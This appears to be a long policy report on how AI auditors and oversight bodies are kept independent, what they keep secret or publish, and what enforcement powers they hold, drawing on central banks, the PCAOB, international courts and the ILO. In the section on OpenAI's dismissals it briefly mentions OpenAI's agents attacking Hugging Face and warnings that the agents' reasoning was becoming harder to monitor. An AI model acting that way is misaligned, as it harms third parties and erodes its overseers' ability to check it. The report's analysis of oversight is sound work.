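| Material misrepresentation in an application, audit report or disclosure | Reports tests that nobody ran | Treats an honest mistake as misrepresentation |
| Conflict of interest that impairs independence | Hides a stake in the company | Objects to a donor who funds critics of AI |
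| Inadequate documentation | Cannot show how it reached a finding | Searches the files until it finds a gap |
| Conduct that reasonably calls integrity, objectivity or competence into question | Copies one report for several clients | Cites the auditor's public criticism of a developer |
| Lapse in cybersecurity | Leaks details of a model's weaknesses | Punishes a minor lapse that others also had |

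The agency needs most of these powers. If an IVO invents results and keeps its approval, honest competitors lose business to it and buyers learn to ignore the label. The threat of withdrawal also gives auditors more to lose from a false report, though in Gujarat that threat alone did not keep them honest.

The ground covering conduct is the broadest, and the word "reasonably" is its main limit. SB 813 does not require a hearing, create an appeal, cap the length of a suspension, or restrict the agency to the six grounds. The agency could add all of these rules in its procedures, and an auditor could still ask a state court to review a decision. By comparison, when the PCAOB punishes an accounting firm, the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

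The length of a suspension matters because it can harm an auditor before anyone has proved anything. Suppose a small IVO earns $3 million a year, half of it from clients who want a state-designated auditor. A six-month suspension would cost it $750,000 even if the agency eventually cleared it, and some clients would not return. An agency that wanted to silence the firm might be able to do so by suspending it, without ever withdrawing its designation.

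The agency reports to the governor of a state where many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters. A governor worried about losing investment could be tempted to act against an auditor whose reports embarrassed a developer. Officials who have promoted a new scheme may also keep a bad auditor because they don't want to admit that they approved it. In both cases, the people who decide whether an auditor keeps its approval have no protection of their own.

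California's law limits the damage from losing a designation. Developers can hire any auditor or none, so an undesignated firm may keep working without the state's label. Losing approval would be much more damaging under the federal FRONTIER AI Act, which would require large developers to have an assessment every six months from a licensed IVO. A firm without a licence could not do those assessments. In Connecticut's pilot, which allows no more than five IVOs, withdrawing one approval could remove a fifth of the supply.

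To show good faith, an agency could give the auditor written charges and time to reply, and have someone other than the official who brought the case decide it. It could publish its reasons, and suspend an auditor before the decision only if there were an immediate danger, such as an open security breach. Recording every lapse and its penalty would also help. If several auditors had the same gaps in their documentation and only the one that had just given a powerful developer a failing audit lost its approval, outsiders would have good reason to suspect retaliation.

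### Measuring independence on paper and in practice

Economists began scoring the independence of central banks to find out whether it kept inflation down. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) coded the laws of 72 countries on 16 questions, scoring each answer from 0 to 1. On dismissal, a law scores 0.83 if the government can remove the governor only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 0 if it can do so unconditionally. Rules about the governor count for a fifth of the total, and limits on lending to the government count for half.

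Gilardi (2002) adapted the method for regulators in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*. His index averages five groups of questions, on the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its powers. The questions about the head also fit the American AI testing centre, which has no statute protecting its director. The table compares the current arrangement with a hypothetical law that would protect the director's job but leave the appointment to the Commerce Secretary.

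| Question about the director | Testing centre now | Imaginary law |
|---|---|---|
| Length of term | None fixed: 0 | Five years: 0.60 |
| Who appoints | Commerce Department: 0 | Commerce Secretary: 0 |
| Dismissal | At will: 0 | Only for reasons unrelated to policy: 0.67 |
| Other government posts | No rule: 0 | Forbidden: 1 |
| Renewal | No limit: 0 | Not allowed: 1 |
| Independence a formal requirement | No: 0 | Yes: 1 |
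| Average | 0 | 0.71 |

Averaging also treats the rules as separate, although in practice a weak removal rule undermines several of the others. If a court struck out the dismissal rule, as in *Slaughter*, the average would fall only from 0.71 to 0.60, even though the president could then end the director's five-year term on any day. Such scores are more useful for finding a body's weakest rule than for ranking bodies.

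Rules may also have little to do with practice, so Cukierman and colleagues counted how often central bank governors left. Their turnover rate is the average number of changes of governor per year. It ranged from 0.03 in Iceland to 0.93 in Argentina, where the average governor lasted about 13 months. They suggested that independence is doubtful above roughly 0.2 to 0.25, because governors then leave at least as often as governments do. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where high turnover was the better predictor of inflation. High inflation may itself get governors dismissed, so turnover need not be the cause.

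Two permanent PCAOB chairs, Duhnke and Williams, left between January 2018 and January 2026, a rate of 0.25 a year. Each left within about six months of the presidency changing parties. Departures for ordinary personal reasons would not follow elections so closely.

Low turnover is harder to interpret because, as Cukierman and colleagues recognised, a governor who always obeys may stay for decades. New bodies also have too short a history for a reliable turnover rate. The American testing centre's director lost the job in April 2026 after four days, and that single event is better evidence of the centre's position than an average over two or three years would be. For expert panels, outsiders could check whether members who publicly disagreed with the appointer left sooner than their colleagues. In California, from 2028, they could compare how often IVOs lose their designation after failing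 a developer with how often they lose it after passing one.

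## What is kept secret and what is published

Oversight bodies usually publish part of their work and keep the rest private. For example, a panel deciding whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon could keep secret its evidence, its discussions, each member's vote or the finding itself, and it would need a different justification for each. Outsiders can compare an auditor's findings with what later happened to the auditor only if someone publishes both.

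### Four kinds of secrecy

A panel that audits an AI model might see the model's answers to questions about pathogens and the developer's notes on how it trained the model. Publishing the answers could help someone make a biological weapon, and publishing the notes would help the developer's competitors. Developers also share more when they expect it to stay private. But if the evidence is secret, outsiders cannot repeat the panel's work or check it for mistakes. The less they can see, the more it matters who chose the panel's members and who can dismiss them.

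When members meet in private, as the ILO's committee on union complaints does, they can try out an idea and drop it once a colleague shows that it is wrong. Privacy also protects a member who hasn't read the papers or who is passing on a minister's wishes.

Secret votes protect members from an appointer who would punish them for how they vote. Secrecy can also hide a link like the one between drug-company ties and votes at the FDA.

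A body may also have reason to withhold or delay the finding itself. If it announces that a particular trick defeats a model's safeguards, attackers can use that trick until the developer fixes the fault. But if it waits, customers keep using a product that the body knows is faulty. A body that publishes no findings also cannot show that it ever reached one its appointer disliked.

Evaluators keep their test questions secret too, so that developers cannot train models on the answers.

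### The judicial trilemma

Publishing members' votes can threaten their independence if they need reappointment to keep their seats. In 2017 the American scholars Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued that courts face a "judicial trilemma", in which a court can fully achieve at most two of independence, accountability and transparency. They drew on interviews with 19 current and former judges at four international courts. Independence is the judges' freedom to decide cases on the facts and the law. Accountability means structural checks on judges, above all the need to win reappointment. Transparency means that outsiders can tell what position each judge took, for instance from published dissents.

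The inequality for second terms, V > d × W, shows why. Accountability through reappointment raises W, the value of another term. Transparency raises d, the amount by which an honest vote reduces the chance of reappointment, because the appointer can see who voted against it. The pressure on a judge is d × W, so a court can remove it by abolishing second terms or keeping its judges' votes secret. If it does neither, a judge can lose the job for voting honestly.

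| Court | Term | Individual positions | What the design weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | Six years, renewable | Secret | Transparency |
| WTO Appellate Body | Four years, renewable once | Any dissent is anonymous | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights, since 2010 | Nine years, once only | Published | Accountability |
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Published | Independence |

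When the EU's court was being founded in 1951, the Belgian delegate, Fernand Muûls, wanted nine-year terms because he thought that six-year renewable ones would make judges dependent on ministers. The Dutch proposed letting judges publish dissents, but both proposals failed. According to the French negotiator who drafted the text, the court got an Advocate General as a sort of compensation. The Advocate General publishes a non-binding opinion on the case before the judges rule, so the public can read that reasoning without learning how any judge voted.

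Hiding votes reduces the pressure but does not remove it. Suppose a panel of nine publishes the tally but not the names, and the appointer spreads the blame evenly. If a known opponent would lose 30 percentage points of their chance of reappointment, each extra vote against now lowers every member's chance by one-ninth of that, or 3.3 points. If a second term is worth $200,000, voting against costs a member about $6,700 on average instead of $60,000. But members who voted with the appointer lose as much as those who did not, and a unanimous decision reveals everyone's vote. Seung Wha Chang lost his second term at the WTO over rulings that did not disclose his opinion.

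### Applying the trilemma to panels and auditors

Guim (2017), in a reply to Dunoff and Pollack, writes that the trilemma also applies to national courts, whose designers face the same choice. It fits expert panels less neatly, and how well it fits depends largely on what accountability means. Jennifer Hillman, who once sat on the WTO Appellate Body, notes in *Independence at the Top of the Triangle* (2017) that Dunoff and Pollack treat short renewable terms as high accountability and a single fixed term as low. A scientific panel can also be accountable by publishing its methods, responding to criticism, correcting its errors and having an outside reviewer check the quality of its reports. A panel with single terms, named dissents and regular reviews would come close to combining independence, accountability and transparency.

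The argument also assumes that members want another term. Dunoff and Pollack concede that it does not apply to judges who do not care about reappointment. Members of the EU's AI panel keep their main jobs, so another term is worth little to most of them, and the Commission could probably publish their individual positions without deterring many from speaking openly. That would change if a seat became a route to research grants or early access to models.

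In another reply, *Independence and Impartiality in The Judicial Trilemma*, Keller and Meier (2017) argue that it is impossible to judge how transparency affects independence without knowing how judges are held accountable. The same caution applies to calls for AI panels to be more open. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to set out competing views, which is harmless if the views are anonymous. Naming who holds each view would be safer if members could serve only once.

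*Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* (de Búrca, 2017) reports that Gleider Hernández suggests adding a fourth value, the court's collective authority. Courts that issue a single opinion may find it easier to persuade governments to comply. A panel of scientists has less to gain from issuing a single opinion, because readers expect scientists to disagree and may distrust a report in which 40 of them appear to agree.

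The trilemma is harsher for auditors. The appointer is usually the audited company, and W is the next contract. The company always knows who wrote the report, so nobody can reduce d by hiding the auditor's position from it. Keeping the report from the public would leave the commercial pressure in place and remove a reason to be careful. The way out is to take away the client's power to reappoint the auditor, as the proposals for pooled audit funds would.

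### When the Federal Reserve's debates became public

The trilemma concerns votes, but publishing discussions can also change how members behave, even if nobody is threatening their seats. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its votes were already public. Staff taped the meetings to help them write minutes, and most members believed the staff then recorded over the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, its chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that staff had been typing up the recordings and keeping the transcripts for years. The Fed then agreed to publish them after a five-year delay.

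Members had not known about the transcripts, so researchers could compare how members talked before and after learning that outsiders would read their words. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the meetings to bland statements.

Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to record whether each member voiced disagreement with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. Members disagreed aloud less often after 1993. Formal votes would not have shown this well, because members often argued against a proposal and then voted for it. The result supports Greenspan's warning, but other things also changed between the periods they compared. For example, Greenspan's reputation grew, which may have made members more reluctant to contradict him.

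Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tried to deal with that problem by comparing newer members with experienced ones. They reasoned that newer members have more to prove and so should react more strongly to an audience. The comparison would largely cancel out anything that affected everyone, such as Greenspan's growing reputation or a change in the economy. They used software to sort the words in each meeting into several dozen topics, and measured how newer members' contributions changed relative to those of experienced colleagues.

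Hansen and colleagues found effects in both directions. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and referred to more data, which suggests that they prepared more thoroughly. When it debated what to do about interest rates, they joined less in the back-and-forth and kept closer to the subjects Greenspan raised. To weigh the two effects, the researchers measured a member's influence by whether the topics they raised turned up later in colleagues' remarks. Newer members became more influential after 1993, so the researchers concluded that better preparation outweighed conformity.

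Influence is an imperfect measure of a good discussion, since a well-prepared but conventional speech may be easy to repeat. The approach also assumes that the gap between new and experienced members would otherwise have stayed the same. Still, the second study probably deserves more weight than the first, because it has a comparison group and covers preparation as well as dissent. Its findings give a panel reason to publish what members say about the evidence but keep their argument over how to respond private.

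Delaying the release of transcripts also makes it harder to base reappointment on what members said. If the EU's AI panel released transcripts after five years, the Commission would make at least two decisions on renewing a member before it could read what that member had said. This works only if Commission officials do not attend the meetings.

### Private criticism with a deadline

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, keeps some of its findings secret to encourage audit firms to fix problems. Its inspection reports have two parts. It publishes the first, which describes faults in particular audits without naming the clients. The second criticises the firm's quality controls, such as how it supervises its staff. Under the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, the second part stays private if the firm fixes the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months.

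The rule gives a firm a strong reason to repair a weakness once inspectors have found it, but less reason to prevent one. Suppose preventing a weakness costs a firm $1 million, repairing it later costs the same, publication would cost $4 million in lost clients, and inspectors find such weaknesses half the time.

| Rule | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of prevention | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
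| Private if repaired | 0.5 × $1 million = $0.5 million | $1 million | Waits, and repairs if caught |
| Published at once | 0.5 × $4 million = $2 million | $1 million | Prevents the weakness |

Immediate publication looks better in this example, but it gives the firm less reason to fix the fault, because the firm has already lost the clients. Inspectors may also hesitate to write down a suspicion that would cost a firm millions, and firms would dispute the wording more.

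Keeping criticisms private works only if the threat to publish them is real. The board first carried out that threat against one of the four largest firms in October 2011, when it published criticisms of Deloitte from a May 2008 report. Inspectors had suggested that Deloitte's culture tolerated auditors who relied on what clients told them without gathering enough evidence. Deloitte's clients and their investors learned this more than three years later. Firms have reason to fear publication, since Albert Nagy (2014) found in *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* that firms lost market share after the board published such criticisms.

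It is much harder to tell whether the private criticisms improved audits. Outsiders cannot read them, and the board that decides whether a problem has been adequately fixed also benefits from reporting that its inspections lead to fixes. In 2023, two decades after the system began, inspectors found serious faults in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, so the figure overstates the problem across the profession, but it is not evidence that private criticism solved it.

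Copying the 12-month period for AI would be a mistake. At the current pace, a leading developer might release six models in that time, so the public would learn about a weakness in a model that few people still used. A few weeks would be better for a fault in a model's safeguards, with longer for slow work such as reorganising a safety team.

### Who edits an AI audit

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore see the material in private and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. If this worked well, readers would get a sound judgement without seeing the secrets behind it. But someone has to decide which facts are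 secrets, and the company has an interest in defining them broadly.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a rule on what evaluators could publish, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in its analysis of California's SB 813. Evaluators could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, but otherwise "should generally not be restricted in what they can publish". They could criticise the developer's risk report and its conduct during the review. They would also see the unredacted report and comment publicly on whether the redacted parts mattered.

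The exception is broad. Anthropic's examples of confidential details include a model's architecture, cost and size, which sometimes bear on risk. An evaluator who believed a model was dangerous partly because it was far larger than its predecessor could publish that conclusion but would have to leave out the difference in size.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest American developers, publicly promised evaluators editorial freedom in September. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that in contract negotiations both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would carry their secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees observe evaluators at work and barring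 evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Those measures would protect secrets, but an employee will speak less frankly to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. An evaluator that can work for only one developer also depends on that developer for all its access, which strengthens the commercial pressure that makes auditors lenient.

Anthropic announced its terms two days after the Reuters story. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers.

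| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

Six METR employees have hardware and office space from Anthropic and access to its internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

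The right to object to redactions is valuable because a company that abused them would face public complaints from an evaluator it had praised. But readers could not judge who was right without seeing the missing text, and METR would have to weigh each complaint against its relationship with Anthropic. The lowest tier gives much less protection, since SecureBio needs permission to publish its review of the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards, which gives SecureBio a reason not to annoy the company now.

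California's SB 813 has a better rule on redactions but applies it to the wrong documents. An IVO may remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the original for five years. A reader might learn, for example, that an IVO had cut two paragraphs about an unrepaired software flaw. A court or a later inquiry could check that description against the original.

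The rule covers the annual reports in which IVOs describe their own methods, governance and funding. It does not cover their audits of AI systems, which the law does not require anyone to publish. The legislature could extend the rule to those audits. It could also name an official to read a sample of the originals, since nobody is now assigned to check them.

Kalkar and colleagues propose deciding in advance who receives which version of an audit, so that nobody has to negotiate each redaction from scratch.

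| Version | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Full report and records | The audited company and the body that approves auditors, plus a regulator or court if the company must correct something |
| Parts that bear on a dispute | The arbitrators or expert panel settling it |
| Findings about the product in use | The developer and the business using its model, without each other's secrets, and also buyers and insurers |
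| Anonymous patterns across many audits | Bodies that write standards or certify evaluators, and policymakers |
| Public statement | Everyone |

In the case of the AI tutor for schools, the tutoring company would learn how the model behaved with pupils but not how the developer had trained it. The public statement would describe what the auditor examined, the overall result and its limitations. If the company disputed a finding on technical grounds, a panel of other approved auditors would review it, and an unresolved dispute would stay visible in the record.

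This improves on a private contract because the company could not suppress a material finding, and an arbitrator with binding authority would settle arguments about access to information. Its weak point is the last row, because a parent would learn that the tutor had passed with limitations but could not read the report that records an unresolved dispute. Requiring the public statement to mention each unresolved dispute in a sentence or two would mostly fix this. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how much protection companies' information needs. Too little protection would discourage companies from granting access, and too much would let them hide findings.

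### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also get information from a company's employees, whom a publication agreement may not protect. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and both linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators.

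Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in the exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says the reason given, without details or anything in writing, was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Korbak thought the real cause was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

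Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI rejected these accounts. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It said it generally keeps employment matters private.

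Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, clearly sympathises with the researchers, but accepts that the public description could fit anything from a pretext to misconduct that left the company no choice. He also notes that an employer may have good legal and ethical reasons to stay silent. The researchers had obvious reasons to present their conduct favourably, and OpenAI, which was about to announce its evaluators, had reasons to protect its reputation.

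OpenAI went on to sign agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November, so the dismissals did not end those relationships as Balesni and Korbak had feared they would. The effect on the remaining employees is harder to see. Employees who are unsure which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably avoid some of the allowed ones. This would reduce what evaluators learn even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

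The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The request is modest, and granting it would also help OpenAI, because a dismissal under a specific written rule is easier to defend. The company could also let a neutral person read its investigation file and publish a conclusion without the private details. According to Reuters, METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, but these would help only if employees could speak frankly without fear of the consequences.

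### An unpublished federal framework

Governments can also keep the rules of a review secret. In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the White House said in August that it would keep the framework secret. The government's civilian testing centre had already stopped publishing its assessments.

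De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, accepts that the government should review models with strong hacking abilities before release and should classify some technical details, but she objects that the secrecy covers far more than the tests. A developer cannot know in advance whether the review will cover its model, when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or how to appeal. About 100 organisations have access to restricted models, and nobody has published how the government chose them.

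For decades, the government has published technical thresholds for export controls on encryption and computer hardware, so companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. An equivalent threshold for AI might be based on the amount of computing used in training, which a developer knows before training starts. Some American bills used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. But this is a crude screen, as De Mooy says, because later training can make a model much more capable without using enough computing to reach the threshold.

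She would also have the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and promptly announce any restriction. This would not reveal any hacking techniques, but it would let outsiders see whether the reviewers ever found a problem or took longer with one company than with its rivals. Without such figures, buyers would learn almost nothing from a developer's announcement that its model had completed the review, because they could not know what the reviewers tested or whether any model had failed.

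Participation is formally voluntary, because an executive order cannot create new legal duties unless an existing law gives the government that power. But that summer the government had used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's leading models for 19 days. A developer considering refusing a review therefore has to guess the consequences.

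## Enforcement powers

Most bodies that check AI systems have no power comparable to the export order that shut down Anthropic's models. When they find a serious problem, they depend on others to act, and often nobody is obliged to.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that different people now build AI systems, check them and have the authority to stop them, and that nothing connects the three groups. They say people have "control" only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and interrupt it while that can still change the outcome. By this test, even an independent auditor has no control if they can only write a report.

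### Six powers, from weak to strong

| Power | What the body does | Who must act for it to have an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Makes its finding public | Buyers, investors, journalists or voters |
| Demand a reply | Requires the company to answer | The company, and outsiders who read the answer |
| Refer | Sends its evidence to a regulator | The regulator |
| Refuse approval | Withholds a licence that the company needs | Nobody, unless the company goes ahead anyway |
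| Fine | Charges the company money | A court, if the company appeals or won't pay |
| Stop | Orders a halt to training, release or use | The company's engineers, and a court if they refuse |

Publishing critical findings puts pressure on a company through the customers who read them. Accounting firms lost market share after the PCAOB published criticisms of their quality controls, because clients could hire another firm. A hospital that has rebuilt its software around one developer's model cannot switch as easily, so it may keep using the model even after reading a critical report.

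A body that can demand a reply creates a record that others can use later. Meta, for example, must respond to its Oversight Board's policy recommendations but need not follow them. Because a company can satisfy a vague duty to reply with a vague letter, Rosenbacke and colleagues would count an answer only if it included a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop the system that someone has used or tested. They would accept a company's admission that it had never tested this power as an honest answer.

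A body without legal powers can refer problems to one that has them. The EU's Scientific Panel does this when it alerts the AI Office to a systemic risk, and the Office then decides whether and how to act.

The power to refuse approval is strong because a company cannot sell its product until it persuades the regulator, whereas a regulator seeking a fine must build its case while the company keeps selling. A deadline can remove this advantage by letting the company proceed if the regulator has not finished in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI, the American testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

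The effect of a deadline for evaluations depends on staffing. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and the centre can evaluate 20 of the 30. If developers may release a model once the deadline passes, ten models a year reach the public without a completed evaluation. If they must wait for the evaluation instead, the centre would be ten models behind after a year, and a new submission would wait about six months. Developers therefore benefit from an underfunded regulator under the first rule, but have a reason to lobby for more funding under the second.

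A fine deters a company that cares only about money when

p × F > G

A fine deters a violation when the chance of having to pay, multiplied by the size of the fine, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. The EU can fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore owe up to €1.2 billion. If it saw a 50 percent chance of paying the maximum, the fine would deter violations worth less than €600 million to it. A developer that valued a two-month lead over its rivals at more than that might treat the fine as a business expense.

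An order to stop can prevent harm that a fine could only punish. It also does the most damage when the regulator is wrong. It works only if someone is technically able to carry it out, and nobody can recall a model whose files thousands of people have downloaded. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require companies to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their advanced systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

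Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed to how the government had stopped Anthropic's models. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had awkwardly resorted to an export law to do so. The most forceful American action against an AI model so far therefore relied on a foreign trade law, with no published test for when a model is too dangerous.

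Supervisors seldom need their strongest power if companies believe they would use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how bank supervisors can move from a question to a warning, then an order, and finally the withdrawal of the bank's licence. In their account, supervisors use the lower steps a thousand times for each time they withdraw a licence. Banks have little reason to heed a warning if they know that no order will follow.

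Enforcement powers are not enough if a regulator hesitates to use them. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers and had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years. It used many of its powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA said afterwards that it needed stronger powers. A regulator may hesitate because closing a large bank could cause the panic it is trying to prevent. An AI regulator would face a similar difficulty if hospitals and government departments depended on the model it wanted to switch off.

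### How the ILO enforces its findings

For a century, the ILO has tried to enforce its findings without the power to fine or stop anyone. Its strongest procedure starts with a complaint that a state is breaking a convention it has ratified. Another state that has ratified the same convention, any delegate to the International Labour Conference, or the Governing Body on its own initiative can start the procedure.

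For a serious complaint, the Governing Body can appoint a commission of inquiry, usually three people who serve in a personal capacity. They hear witnesses, reach findings and recommend changes with deadlines. The government then has three months to accept the recommendations or take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, whose decision would be final.

If the government still does not comply, Article 33 of the ILO Constitution lets the Governing Body recommend to the Conference whatever action it considers "wise and expedient to secure compliance", and the Conference then votes on it. The 1919 text provided for economic measures against defaulting governments, but the members dropped that language in 1946. In practice, the ILO asks others to put pressure on the government.

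The Conference first did this over forced labour in Myanmar. In 1996, 25 worker delegates complained that the military government was breaking the Forced Labour Convention, which the country had ratified in 1955. The government refused to let the commission of inquiry into the country, so the commission interviewed about 250 witnesses in neighbouring countries. In 1998 it reported that soldiers and officials routinely forced civilians to carry army supplies and build roads. It recommended that the government change the law, end the practice and punish those responsible.

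In June 2000 the Conference adopted measures that would take effect that November unless Myanmar complied first. It asked governments, employers, unions and other international organisations to review their dealings with the country and make sure these did not help forced labour continue.

Myanmar's response was slow and partial. The government issued a new order against forced labour weeks before the deadline, accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002, and in 2007 agreed to a procedure for victims to complain. In 2012 it replaced the colonial-era laws that had allowed officials to demand labour, and the ILO lifted its last restrictions in 2013.

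The ILO resolution probably deserves some of the credit, but how much is unclear. The United States cited it in a 2003 law banning imports from Myanmar, though Congress acted after an attack on the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi. The military also handed power to a nominally civilian government in 2011, for reasons that went well beyond labour law. The clearest effect was that a government that had kept the commission out later let an ILO official work in the country for years, a level of access many AI evaluators have not had.

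The second case, Belarus, went much worse. An ILO commission of inquiry reported in 2004 that the government was interfering with independent unions. The strongest penalty came from the European Union, which withdrew trade preferences from Belarus in 2007 because the government had not carried out the commission's recommendations. The ILO did not use Article 33, its own strongest measure, until June 2023, 16 years later. By then the Belarusian authorities had dissolved the independent unions and imprisoned their leaders, one of whom was a member of the ILO's Governing Body.

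The Conference turned to Myanmar again after the 2021 military coup. A new commission reported in October 2023 on forced labour in the army and violence against trade unionists. On 5 June 2025 the Conference adopted Article 33 measures by consensus, with objections from China, Russia, Laos and Belarus, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *The ILO Invocation of Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025). Just Style, a clothing trade publication, reported that the resolution asked members, businesses and unions to examine investments, supply chains, arms supplies and jet fuel that might support the military.

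Myanmar said it had been "actively implementing" the recommendations and accused the ILO of ignoring its progress, according to Newswav's *Myanmar slams UN labour resolution*. Eleven Myanmar's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025) reported that the labour ministry called the decision political and predicted it would not affect any business.

Supporters of the resolution also knew that its effect depended on others. A campaigner quoted in Fortify Rights' *International Labour Organization governing body adopts landmark measures to address abuses* (2025) said, "Words are not enough." A month later, ITUC-Asia Pacific's *The Fight Is Not Over* (2025) described the resolution as a tool that unions still had to get others to use.

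When the ILO asks for help, its resolutions reach companies and workers through their own organisations as well as through governments, because employers and unions vote at its Conference. A body that checked AI could make similar requests of the organisations that AI developers depend on. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make outside supervision a condition of their funding, insurance, computing power and contracts. A cloud provider could cut off a developer faster than a court could, but it might be reluctant to do so if it also owned shares in the developer.

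### Where the AI arrangements stand

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the weakest of the current arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, according to the National Law Review, and companies need not publish the audits. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

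The accord also leaves open what a board committee must do when the auditor reports a serious fault. The directors could delay a release, or they could note the problem and accept management's assurance. The accord may be most useful as a draft for legislation, since the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company that has publicly agreed to outside audits will find it harder to argue that a law requiring them is impractical.

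California's SB 813, now law, regulates AI auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs), but developers do not have to hire them. Its main sanction is to withdraw an IVO's designation. In court, an IVO's assessment can be relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The original 2025 bill would have presumed that a certified developer sued for injury or property damage had taken reasonable care, leaving the injured person to prove otherwise.

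The change makes sense because developers choose their auditors and an audit covers one version of a model. If a school's AI tutor gave a pupil dangerous advice, the developer could show the jury a favourable IVO report, the family's lawyers could ask whether the auditor had tested for that kind of advice, and the jury could decide how much weight the report deserved. However, developers get less legal benefit from hiring a strict auditor than they would have under the first bill, so fewer may hire one. Connecticut offers a little more, since companies that pass an assessment in its pilot scheme can use it as support in civil cases.

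From 2028, Illinois law will require large developers of frontier models to undergo a yearly audit of how they assess catastrophic risk, carried out by competent auditors who are financially independent of the developers. Kalkar and colleagues describe a duty to undergo the audit, not to pass it.

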